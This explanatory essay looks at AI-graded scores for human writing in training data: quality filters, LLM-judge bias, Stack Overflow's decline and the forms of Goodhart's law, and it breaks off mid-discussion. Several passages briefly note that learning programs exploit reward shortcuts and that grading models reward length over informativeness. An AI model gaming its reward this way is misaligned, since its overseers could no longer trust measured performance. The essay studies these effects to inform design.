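# AI-assigned scores for human contributions to training data: reward hacking and the comparison with social credit

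## What does it mean to let an AI score what people write for training data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text called training data. People wrote much of this text and posted a good part of it on public forums. Developers do not train on everything they collect. They already use other AI models to grade text, and they use the grades to help choose what a new model will learn from. Writers usually never see these grades. Several researchers and companies have proposed paying writers according to such grades or giving well-graded work more readers. Once grades affect writers' pay or readership, they can change what people write.

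### From a forum answer to a reward

Suppose a programmer answers a stranger's question about why a database query runs slowly. An AI developer copies the page, along with many others, and runs a small program called a quality filter to remove the obvious junk. The developer then sends the remaining pages to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade texts. The judge receives the answer with a rubric, a written description of what deserves a high mark, and returns a score, say 7 out of 10. The developer keeps everything that scores above 6, so the answer enters the training set. Training on it slightly changes the new model's internal settings, making the model a little better at predicting similar text.

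Suppose the forum now starts showing the programmer the 7 beside her answer and pays her seventy cents for it. The score becomes a reward signal, which is feedback that a learner, human or machine, adjusts its behaviour to increase. She may respond by testing her next fix before she posts it. She may also discover that the same fix gets an 8 if she adds headings and a confident summary. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. The term comes from machine learning, where programs that learn by trial and error often find such shortcuts. Goodhart's law is the corresponding observation about people, that a measure becomes less reliable once they gain by doing well on it.

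Language models can already grade forum posts. Alejandro Botas, in a project he wrote up with Matt Brooks and Rob Gordon, ran them over every fourth post since 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The models were given a rubric and some context from earlier posts, and scored each post from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sound reasoning and use of evidence. Botas left out accuracy because it was hard to put into a workable rubric. He compared the grades with karma, the score a post gets from readers' votes, and found that stronger models gave grades closer to karma. He takes this as a sign that the grades capture real quality to some extent, but concedes that a text can contain clues to things that predict karma and have nothing to do with quality, such as who wrote it.

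Besides grading, the project put author leaderboards online, and Gordon built a writing assistant with five AI reviewers that comment on drafts along the dimensions that had correlated with karma. The project paid nobody and supplied no training set, but a writer on that forum can now have a draft reviewed against much the same rubrics and revise it before posting.

### A text, its effect and its author

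"Scoring contributions" can refer to different kinds of scores. A quality score is an AI's rating of how good a text seems, judged from the words alone. An attribution score is an estimate of how much a piece of training data changed a model's performance or one of its outputs. A contributor score is attached to a person and accumulates from the scores of their writing.

A contribution's quality score and attribution score can differ widely. A polished answer to a question that appears ten thousand times in the model's training data will get a high quality score and an attribution score near zero. A misspelt note about an undocumented bug in last week's software release may get a low quality score but a high attribution score.

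Some evidence suggests that a text's value to a model also differs from its value to readers. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) simulates an arrangement in which an AI company picks out questions that its model handles badly, ranks them by how much the model could learn from them, and offers the best to a forum, which publishes only those that suit its community. The simulation used real questions from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. It measured value to the forum by view counts and value to the model by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The questions with the most value to the model were often not the ones that drew readers. Even so, when the simulated company learned from experience what the forum would accept, the company obtained 51 to 63 per cent of the learning value,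 and the forum 58 to 70 per cent of the engagement, that the researchers estimated for two sides that shared all their information.

Perplexity is a rough proxy. A string of random characters has high perplexity, but there is nothing to learn from it. The simulation also measured perplexity before training, so the measurement could at best predict an attribution score.

Scoring contributors has different stakes from scoring texts, because a person's score stays with them when they write something new. The leaderboards on the Effective Altruism Forum are contributor scores, since they rank people by the grades their posts receive. If a filter used such a ranking, it could give a good new post less weight because its writer had a poor record.

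### How a filter becomes a reward

The same judge and rubric can serve as a silent filter or as a reward. As a filter, they will mistakenly exclude some good text and let in some bad, but writers carry on as before because no feedback reaches them. Feedback could reach them through several channels.

The cheapest way to reward contributors is to show the score. Fono and colleagues point out that forum members mostly contribute unpaid, for reputation, reciprocity and a sense of belonging. A visible score may therefore be enough to motivate them.

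More proposals use the scores to set pay than for any other purpose. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (2025) describes an auction that sets contributors' pay by combining a quality score with an estimate of how much their data would improve the model. Contributors also receive a token that gives them a lasting stake in the model's later usefulness. In *LMM-Incentive* (2025), a model that handles both images and text rates what users post, and the platform uses the ratings to work out which rewards serve it best. The rewards must leave nobody worse off for taking part, and nobody should gain by passing for a better or worse contributor than they are. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, wants a price closer to attribution. Its *Content Independence Day* (2025) compares an AI system's knowledge to a Swiss cheese and proposes to value new content by how far it fills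 the holes.

The reward for a high score can be visibility instead of money. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) studies websites that compete for a place in AI-written answers. When a site rewrites a page, the page moves up if an LLM finds new, verifiable facts in it, but loses some of that credit if the rewrite looks like manipulation. The paper argues for the bonus on the grounds that penalties alone can limit manipulation but leave a site no profitable way to improve. The design also caps the credit for any single rewrite to limit how much reward a site can farm from it. It rewards pages for their use in answers, but the same method could reward their use in training.

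Privileges would work much as they do with karma. A forum could let high scorers skip the moderation queue or edit other people's posts. The remaining way to reward a high score is to promise that any text above a certain score will enter the training set. Most people would not care about that, but some writers say they would pay for it.

### Why anyone would want this

The case for rewards starts from a shortage of human contributions. Stack Overflow received 207,169 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. In September 2026 it received 969, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Yearly totals fell from 1,336,266 in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

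The monthly question counts differ between reports. For June 2026, PPC Land reported 1,076 questions and Cornelißen, some two months later, reported 1,705. For July, PPC Land reported 1,442 and Cornelißen 1,175. The public database leaves out deleted questions, which can explain the lower July count but not the higher June one. These differences hardly matter compared with the overall fall of more than 99 per cent.

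The cause of the drop is less clear than its size. Question numbers had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, and many users blame a culture of quickly closed questions and rudeness to beginners. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's rules on AI content also affected the numbers, so generative AI cannot account for all of the later drop. Still, the fall from around 100,000 questions a month to under 20,000 within two years is hard to explain without generative AI.

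The loss to a model's training data depends on which questions disappear and who stops answering. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Sharma and Li, which found that in the first months after ChatGPT's launch, questions on familiar topics fell by 13.4 per cent while those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent. That shift would suit AI developers, since the model can already answer the familiar questions. But the data end in 2023, and the site now receives fewer questions in a month than the 1,672 or so that made up that rise. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors points to a more serious loss: the members with the highest reputation have been withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

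Stack Overflow disputes claims that it is dying. In a reply that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes, the company grants that 64 per cent of the developers it surveyed visit less often for simple questions, but says they also report asking more advanced ones and using the site to check AI answers. It also says that AI developers use its "human-validated content" to train and improve models. This dependence is why the decline worries model developers as well as people who run forums.

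Forum votes already score some writing, but most text on the web and all unpublished drafts have never been voted on. Forums also lose voters as they shrink. A language model can grade all of this text at little cost, and even a crude grade may be better than none.

Rewards might not bring people back to the forums. Many askers left because a chatbot replies in seconds and never closes a question as a duplicate, and paying people to answer would not change that. Fono and colleagues instead address the lack of questions by having the AI company supply them, with no money involved. They argue that if a forum took payments from AI companies, its members might feel that others were selling what they had given for free, and the forum might drift towards its sponsor's interests.

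### Writing to influence models

Some people already write with future models in mind, and for them being included in the training set is itself the reward. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the best-known case for this in *You Should Write More Online*. Models learn facts, values and preferences from the text they train on, so he argues that publishing nothing means "erasing yourself" from what later models will know. In his view, much of the value of writing today comes from getting things into language models, and the effect may compound if those models produce training data for their successors. Gwern would pay to have his website included in the training sets. In an interview quoted by hsu.cy (2025), he calls writing "voting on the future of the shoggoth", using a nickname for language models taken from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

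In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander doubts that writing for training data achieves much. He grants that a model can pass on what a writer knows, but only until it can review the evidence equally well by itself. He thinks changing what a model believes is harder. Companies train their models further after the models have learned from the raw text, and he expects this later training to determine the model's beliefs on a subject like religion. If the model instead averaged everything in its training data, one essay would have almost no effect against millennia of argument, and the advantage would go to whoever published 5,000 novels on the theme.

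The software engineer Sean Goedecke has a more modest motive in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*. He wants chatbots to repeat his ideas to other engineers. He advises writing more, keeping it outside paywalls and changing nothing else. He sees no point in flattering the models, because a model makes no conscious choice about what to take from its training data. That argument holds for training itself, but it is weaker where an LLM judge grades the text beforehand, since the judge may well favor a certain style. Goedecke half expects this. He writes that if such a style exists, internet writers and AI labs could end up at war, much as Google's search team is with the people who try to game its rankings.

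Writers who want to influence the model complicate the plan to reward inclusion in the training data. They don't need to be paid, and some of them are very good. But a promise of inclusion appeals most to people with something to promote, and they want to know how much their text changed the model. That is a question of attribution, and the answer is a poor guide to whether the text is good.

### What exists and what is only proposed

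As of December 2026, no forum appears to both have an AI assess what a post is worth for training and give the writer something in return. The schemes for pay and reach described above are designs, and Fono and colleagues tested theirs only in simulation. Cloudflare wrote in July 2025 that it did not yet know all the answers and was working on them with economists and computer scientists.

Parts of the loop exist. The social network X has published code for its main feed. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras found a component that gives posts a "quality score" and a "slop score" and grades replies from 0 to 3. If those scores determine how many people see a post, X already rewards writers with reach based on an AI's judgement. The published code doesn't show whether they do, because the prompts and several modules are missing. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the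 German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also calls the role of X's AI model Grok in prioritising posts unclear. Either way, a post's rank in a feed doesn't measure its value for training.

Vana, a company whose network lets people pool their personal data and license it to AI developers, comes closest on the training side. Winn reports in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* that more than 140,000 users contributed their Reddit posts, comments and messages to train a model that writes Reddit posts, and that they kept ownership of the resulting model. Winn also writes that users earn rewards in proportion to how much their data helped to train a model, which would be payment by attribution, but other descriptions of the system don't support this. ChainCatcher's *The first data DAO behind the AI era, Vana* explains that the Reddit pool valued each contribution by the user's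 karma, so the scores came from other Reddit users' votes on existing posts. According to Vana's *DataDAO Rewards*, payouts at the level of whole pools depend on access fees, trading in the pool's own token and the number of contributors.

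## How does an AI judge the quality of a text, and whose writing does it favour?

When OpenAI collected training data for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, it relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to judge quality. Its dataset, WebText, included only web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. For GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI turned those human choices into an automatic score. It trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from random web pages. The classifier could then score pages that no Reddit user had voted on.

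The voters were not typical readers. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite figures for 2016 in which 71 per cent of Reddit's users were male, 59 per cent were aged 18 to 29, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one. They also found that 1 per cent of the web domains in OpenWebText, a public replica of WebText, supplied 75 per cent of its documents. The biggest suppliers included British and American news organisations such as the BBC and the *Guardian*.

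Reddit votes went into a later filter more directly. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a public dataset, DCLM, using a very small classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words. They trained it with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written instructions and answers, as examples of good text, and random web pages as bad examples. The classifier scored each page by how confidently it placed the page with the good examples, and they kept the top 10 per cent.

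They compared this with other choices of good examples by training a model on each filtered dataset and scoring it on 22 benchmark tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The model scored 41.0 when the examples were Reddit explanations and AI-written answers, 37.5 with a mixture like OpenAI's for GPT-3, 35.7 with Wikipedia alone, and 34.7 with pages linked from popular Reddit posts. Reddit votes had helped to choose both the best set of examples and the worst, so the form of the text probably mattered more than the votes. Both parts of the best set consist of a question or request followed by a clear answer, and many benchmark tasks have a similar form.

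The examples used to train a quality filter can decide whether it scores the same kind of text high or low. GPT-3's filter, whose good examples included a lot of news, scored news reports highly. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the DCLM filter and found that it gave some well-formed news-style text scores close to zero. A likely reason is that the DCLM filter's bad examples are random web pages, where news is common, while its good examples are questions and answers, where news is rare. A journalist paid according to these scores could have lost most of her income between 2020 and 2024 without writing any worse.

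### From an LLM's grades to a filter

An LLM can also judge texts by a written rubric, which the DCLM filter did not have. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, documented this method in detail in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They cut FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 snapshots of the public web, down to a dataset called FineWeb-Edu.

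Their rubric awards a page up to five points, one at a time, for how useful it would be for teaching at school. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertisements surround it. It earns a second for touching on educational matters in a superficial or disorganised way, and a third for introducing key concepts from school curricula. Only a page perfectly suited to teaching gets all five. Penedo and colleagues tried several formats and found that adding up points worked best, because the LLM can consider each criterion separately. They aimed the rubric at younger pupils so that the LLM would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

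Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, graded 460,000 random pages in this way. Having an LLM grade everything would have cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu alone, less than a tenth of FineWeb, would cost about 46 million dollars with one of Google's cheaper models. Penedo and colleagues instead trained a small program to imitate Llama's grades. It takes an embedding of the page, a list of numbers that represents its content, and computes a grade as a weighted sum of those numbers. They fitted the weights on 410,000 of the graded pages and kept the other 50,000 for checking. Scoring all of FineWeb then took the equivalent of 6,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

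In the last step, Penedo and colleagues rounded the grades and kept every page with at least a 3. This discarded about 91 per cent of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens. To test the filter, they trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 33 to 37 per cent, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 per cent. These gains are large for a change in the data alone, but they are also the ones one would most expect, since the filter selects text for its use in school and the benchmarks consist of exam questions. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between these benchmarks and others, such as HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completions of everyday descriptions.

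The small program reproduced Llama's decisions to keep or drop a page fairly well, with an F1 score of 82 per cent, a measure that counts both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages. This score measures agreement with Llama, whose own decisions may be wrong. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), people graded pages with the same rubric, and their grades averaged 0.77 points below the LLM's. The threshold for keeping a page is 3 on a scale of 5, so a gap of that size could change the decision on many pages. The sample was unusual, though, because it consisted of the pages whose filter scores had changed most when an AI rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia.

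Open research projects still use this method. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the FineWeb-Edu prompt for many languages, changing only the language named in it. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a newer Llama model to grade 500,000 German pages for coherence, information value and educational quality, then trained a small model to predict each grade. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with a second one trained partly on an LLM's grades for educational quality. Commercial practice is harder to describe because companies treat their data selection methods as trade secrets, but Penedo and colleagues report that Meta and Microsoft used classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's for Llama 3 and Phi-3.

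It remains unclear what these classifiers pick up. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples and used it to select French text. A model trained on that text did better on average than a model trained on text selected by a French classifier. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the classifier learned something that good writing has in common across languages or just formatting that the good examples share in every language.

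An AI can also rank texts well but give them the wrong scores. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compared LLMs' grades with human ones in 35 languages. One of Google's models, Gemma 3 27B, was among the worst at matching the grades from 0 to 5 that people gave to pages, but it was relatively good at putting the pages in the right order. A developer who keeps the best tenth of the web needs only the right order, while a forum that pays ten cents a point also needs the scores to be right.

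### What the score measures

Filters like DCLM's learn from two piles of text, one good and one ordinary. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what the resulting score means. They are researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford. Call the good pile HQ, for high quality, and the ordinary web pile LQ. For a text x, p_HQ(x) is the probability of drawing x from the good pile, and p_LQ(x) is the probability of drawing it from the web pile. If the classifier learns from equally many texts of each kind and makes the best possible use of them, its score is

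s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

The score is the chance that a text came from the good examples, given that it came from either those or the ordinary web. It depends only on the ratio between the text's probabilities in the two groups, so a text can score higher by being more like the good examples or less like the ordinary web.

Suppose text A has a probability of 4 in the good pile and 4 in the web pile, in some very small unit. Its score is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. Text B has a probability of 1 in the good pile and 0.1 in the web pile, so its score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Text A is four times as typical of good writing as text B, but it scores lower because text like it is much more common on the ordinary web.

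A text's score therefore depends on what everybody else writes. If the web filled up with simple explanations in the style of r/ExplainLikeImFive, p_LQ would rise for all of them. A retrained filter would then give them lower scores, even though their wording had not changed. The formula does not apply directly to FineWeb-Edu, whose filter imitates an LLM's grades instead of distinguishing between two sets of texts.

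Because of its formula, a strict two-pile filter picks out web text that resembles only the part of the good pile least like the ordinary web. Many developers assume that it finds text resembling the good examples as a whole. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models on more and more strictly filtered data. As the filter got stricter, accuracy on ARC's easier questions generally rose, because the part of the good pile it favoured turned out to be closest to the benchmarks. The models' ability to predict the good examples usually improved at first and then got worse. With some sets of good examples, the strictest filtering left a model worse at this than no filtering.

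Filtered web text can even be better for training than the good examples given to the filter. To show this, Nait Saada and colleagues needed a set of good examples large enough to train a model on, so they ran a first filter over the web and kept the top 20 per cent. They used this set as the good examples for a second filter and kept the top 1 per cent of the web. A model trained on the first set reached an accuracy of 50.1 per cent, and a model trained on the second filter's selection reached 53.8 per cent.

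It is therefore well established that filtering improves benchmark results. Nait Saada and colleagues devised a test of whether the scores also measure quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, they reason, a model trained on the clean one should predict the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text itself. This is possible because training is imperfect, and clean text can be so much easier to learn from that it makes up for the second model's advantage of having trained on the same kind of text as the test. They first tried the test on text that they had deliberately damaged by shuffling the words in some of the documents. Datasets with less damage mostly passed against datasets with more. When they ranked datasets by filter score instead, this pattern disappeared. They conclude that the score reflects similarity of style or subject more than quality, and that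 the main use of a filter is to remove bad text, not to pick out a small "golden" subset.

The test is demanding, since even an excellent chemistry textbook would not teach a model to predict restaurant reviews. Li and colleagues also found that keeping the top 10 per cent gave better results than keeping the top 15 or 20, so the upper end of the scale carries some information. But the benchmark results concern millions of pages at once. They show that high-scoring pages make good training data as a group, and they give no reason to think that a page with a score of 0.95 is better than one with 0.90. That is good enough for a developer, but a writer whose pay depended on the difference would have grounds for complaint.

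### Do LLM judges agree with readers?

An LLM judge with a rubric might do better than a small classifier, since it can follow an argument instead of just recognising a type of text. One way to check is to compare its grades with the opinions of human readers, as Botas did in his project with Brooks on the Effective Altruism Forum. Even with his simplest prompt, which asked only for a rating of a post's "holistic epistemic quality" (roughly, how well it helps readers reach true beliefs), stronger models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series gave ratings that correlated more closely with karma, the forum's vote-based score. Giving one model, GPT-5 mini, a more careful prompt also raised the correlation. Botas thinks it unlikely that the models simply remembered which posts were popular, because the correlation was much the same for posts written after their training data ended.

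A commenter on the write-up doubted that the grades reflected reasoning much. Tone and complex language also correlate with karma, so a model that rewarded those would produce grades that matched the votes without evaluating the arguments. Another commenter noticed that a news update with job listings had received a particularly high grade for epistemic quality.

Length could have the same effect. According to *norms and features for the forum*, a post by someone who had read the forum for seven years, the average forum post has 1,235 words, while posts with at least 125 karma average 2,600. LLM judges also tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an LLM compares chatbots' answers, has a length-controlled version. Li and colleagues use that version to evaluate their own model.

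Botas accepted much of this. He expects the models' grades to be worse than karma for now, but he argues that even a crude measure can help, which is why the forum has karma. He also found that the grades depended on what the models were asked to assess. Grades for quality followed karma more closely than grades for controversy did, while grades for controversy better predicted the number of comments.

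This shows that the models can distinguish quality from controversy, but they may still mistake polish for quality. Better models agree more with karma, but that does not rule this out, because a better model would also be better at recognising the style that readers on that forum reward. A cleaner test would grade the same argument in plain and in polished prose. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* ran a similar test on the FineWeb-Edu filter, and the Wikipedia-style versions scored higher in all 26 subject areas.

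*Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* measures how closely models agree with people. GPT-5.2 Pro rated 55 research papers, and its ratings correlated with those of human evaluators at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the quality being rated. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

Under the usual statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.5 means that the model and the human evaluators agree on which of two papers is better about two times in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss. Human evaluators also disagree with one another, so no judge could agree with them perfectly. The blogger philosophybear, in *I’ve Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, hopes that AI could help find good writing that goes unread, since spotting quality is easier than producing it. A model that agrees with human evaluators this often is much better suited to finding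 such writing than to deciding which of two writers should get the money.

### Whose writing scores low?

Besides random errors, a judge makes errors that repeatedly affect the same people. Gururangan and colleagues looked for these repeated errors by rebuilding GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and running it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all roughly the same kind of writing, and researchers can match each school to census data on its area.

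Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places got higher scores. The filter gives each article a probability of being high quality. By the researchers' estimates, a school's average was one percentage point higher for every 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, doubling of house prices or quadrupling of the number of pupils.

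Each of these effects is small, but they add up. One school might be in an entirely urban county, in a neighbourhood where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs 800,000 dollars. Another of the same size and type might be in an entirely rural county, where 20 per cent have degrees and a typical home costs 100,000 dollars. By the study's estimates, the first school's articles would average about 12 points more. All the factors together explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, so many other things matter too.

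Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality to see whether better articles from wealthier schools could justify the gap. The scores agreed with none of these measures well. The filter gave much the same scores to 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets as to 7,700 from unreliable ones. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, it gave higher scores to non-fiction and novels than to poetry and plays.

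Subject and style affected scores much more than place did. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces from the school papers, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points more than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points more. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. A short, personal article about the school canteen would therefore tend to score low, even if it was accurate.

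Other filters favour different kinds of text. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about me" and "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites, which showed what the owners did and where they lived. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Some of the quality classifiers selected pages largely by subject matter, so people in different occupations lost pages at different rates.

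Even simple rules without any AI had this effect. One widely used set, which checks features such as length, repetition and symbols, removed 16 per cent of counsellors' pages and 42 per cent of jewellery designers'. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26 per cent for Northern Europe to 31 per cent for Eastern Asia. When Lucy and colleagues read pages on some of the subjects that filters often remove, they found lists of products whose main content had probably been pictures, so there is some reason to exclude those pages from a collection of text.

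There is less evidence on dialect. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb predicted tweets in African American English better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu. It was also better at predicting Reddit posts in general, so the filter may have removed this dialect along with informal writing of every kind.

Writers from countries where English is not the main language can have their work excluded before any quality filter is applied. Developers first remove pages that a program fails to recognise as English. Lucy and colleagues found that this step can remove English text from such countries, partly because the programs treat each page as containing only one language. Developers can check for such errors in advance. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training set, reports a test of its language filter on a collection of English from nine countries, where every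 rejection had to be a mistake.

Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' official marks, so it would be of little use for telling good essays from bad ones. The essay question affected the scores far more than the quality of the writing did. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored high, and essays on whether it is best to travel in a group scored low, perhaps because candidates wrote about their own trips. The study did not compare these essays with native speakers' work, so it cannot show whether the filter marks second-language writers down.

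The same study found that school newspapers in counties that leaned Democratic tended to score higher. Those counties are also more urban and better educated, and nobody measured the politics of the articles, so this is weak evidence of a political preference. In the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs*, Wu (2026) says that web datasets over-represent majority perspectives and often contain too much text in an encyclopedic tone like Wikipedia's. A filter that learns from such data could pass on both tendencies.

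These studies all examined filters that decide which pages to keep. The same preferences would matter more in a contributor score. A judge's random errors would largely cancel out over a hundred posts, leaving the writer's average fairly accurate, but a bias against first-person writing would not. Someone who always writes from experience would lose a few points on every post, and her low score would look more certain the more she wrote.

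## Why does a score stop tracking quality once writers are rewarded for it?

Quality filters and LLM judges make mistakes even when writers know nothing about the score. Once the score brings in money or readers, writers have a reason to find and exploit those mistakes. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, warned that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone relies on them for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. On a forum, the pattern is that high-scoring posts tend to be good. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a pattern can break down.

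Regressional Goodhart needs no cheating at all. Suppose a post's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A post that scores 10 points above average probably owes some of that to quality and some to luck. The best estimate of its quality is

expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies between posts. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the post is probably only 5 points better than average. Equal variances are generous to the judge, since they imply a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality. At 0.5, roughly GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with human evaluators in *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, a lead of 10 points would shrink to 2.5, though the evaluators make errors too, so this may be too harsh on the model.

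Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, but it does little harm. A forum that knows how much quality and error vary can shrink every lead by the right amount, and the top-scoring post still has the highest expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that such ordinary error belongs under the law at all. The harm grows when a few errors are enormous. If a judge gives full marks to any post containing a certain odd phrase, posts with that phrase will make up most of the top of the ranking. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the frequency of such extreme errors determines whether pushing the score ever higher is merely useless or harmful.

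In extremal Goodhart, the reward leads writers to produce posts outside the range in which the score tracked quality. For example, the scorer may have learned from posts that had at most 20 links to sources, and among those, posts with more links were better on average. A post with 300 links could then get a top score, even though it is probably a list rather than an argument.

Causal Goodhart happens when people treat a sign of quality as a cause of it. If careful writers tend to use headings, a forum might make headings compulsory. Scores would go up without the arguments improving, and readers could no longer use headings to tell who had been careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in AI training, where a model that grades answers may learn to favour long ones because informative answers tend to be long.

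Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people exploit a score for their own goals. A supplement seller might write well-sourced posts about sleep that all mention his product. A developer who selects for high scores would then also select for his advertising. Rewards can also lead people to create the problem they are paid to solve. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a forum paid for answers to hard questions, members might post hard questions they could already answer.

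### Ten hours of work

Most writers would not set out to game a score, but they do have to decide how to spend their time. Suppose a writer has ten hours for a forum post. Each hour on substance, such as testing a fix or checking a source, adds 1 to the score and 1 to the post's value for readers. Each hour of restyling adds 1.5 to the score and 0.1 to the value. Before the forum pays for scores, she spends nine hours on substance and one on restyling.

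| Hours on substance / restyling | Score if restyling earns 1.5 an hour | Score if restyling earns 0.8 an hour | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 / 1 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| 5 / 5 | 12.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 0 / 10 | 15 | 8 | 1 |

If she cares only about the score, she spends all ten hours on restyling. Her score rises from 10.5 to 15, which the forum's statistics would record as a 43 per cent improvement, while the value of the post falls from 9.1 to 1. If restyling earned only 0.8 points an hour, she would give up even the one hour she used to spend on it, and readers would get slightly more than before. The judge can therefore reward restyling without doing this damage, as long as an hour of it earns less than an hour of other work.

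Whether more restyling keeps raising the score also matters. If a chatbot can polish the post in a minute for 3 extra points, and further polishing earns nothing, the writer will polish it once and spend the remaining time on substance. Readers lose almost nothing, although a writer who refuses to use the chatbot scores 3 points lower than an equally good one who uses it.

Economists call this a multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same time, and a fixed wage can be best even when part of the job can be measured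 well.

A forum that followed this advice would pay the same for every post. That removes the reason to restyle posts, but also any extra reason to work on their substance, so it suits people who would have done careful work anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A forum could do something similar by running all posts through the same formatting program, so that nobody gains by spending hours on formatting.

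### When a score improves the writing

Scoring people does not necessarily backfire, but much of the early theory treats every response to a score as cheating. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other can spend money or effort changing their own features to get accepted. The paper's example is a school that admits children by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents can respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

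A developer can allow for gaming when setting the rule. If writers will add up to 2 points of polish to get into a training set, a developer who wants posts that deserve a 6 can set the bar at 8. Good writers then have to polish too, which wastes their time. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using assumptions about how much spammers would lose by changing their messages. It classified more accurately than a standard method even when there was little gaming and those assumptions were partly wrong. They think keeping the rule secret is a poor substitute, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions.

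In the game, the rule-maker earns credit only for judging people as they were before they responded to the rule. A programmer who tests her fix because the score rewards working fixes would therefore count as a manipulator.

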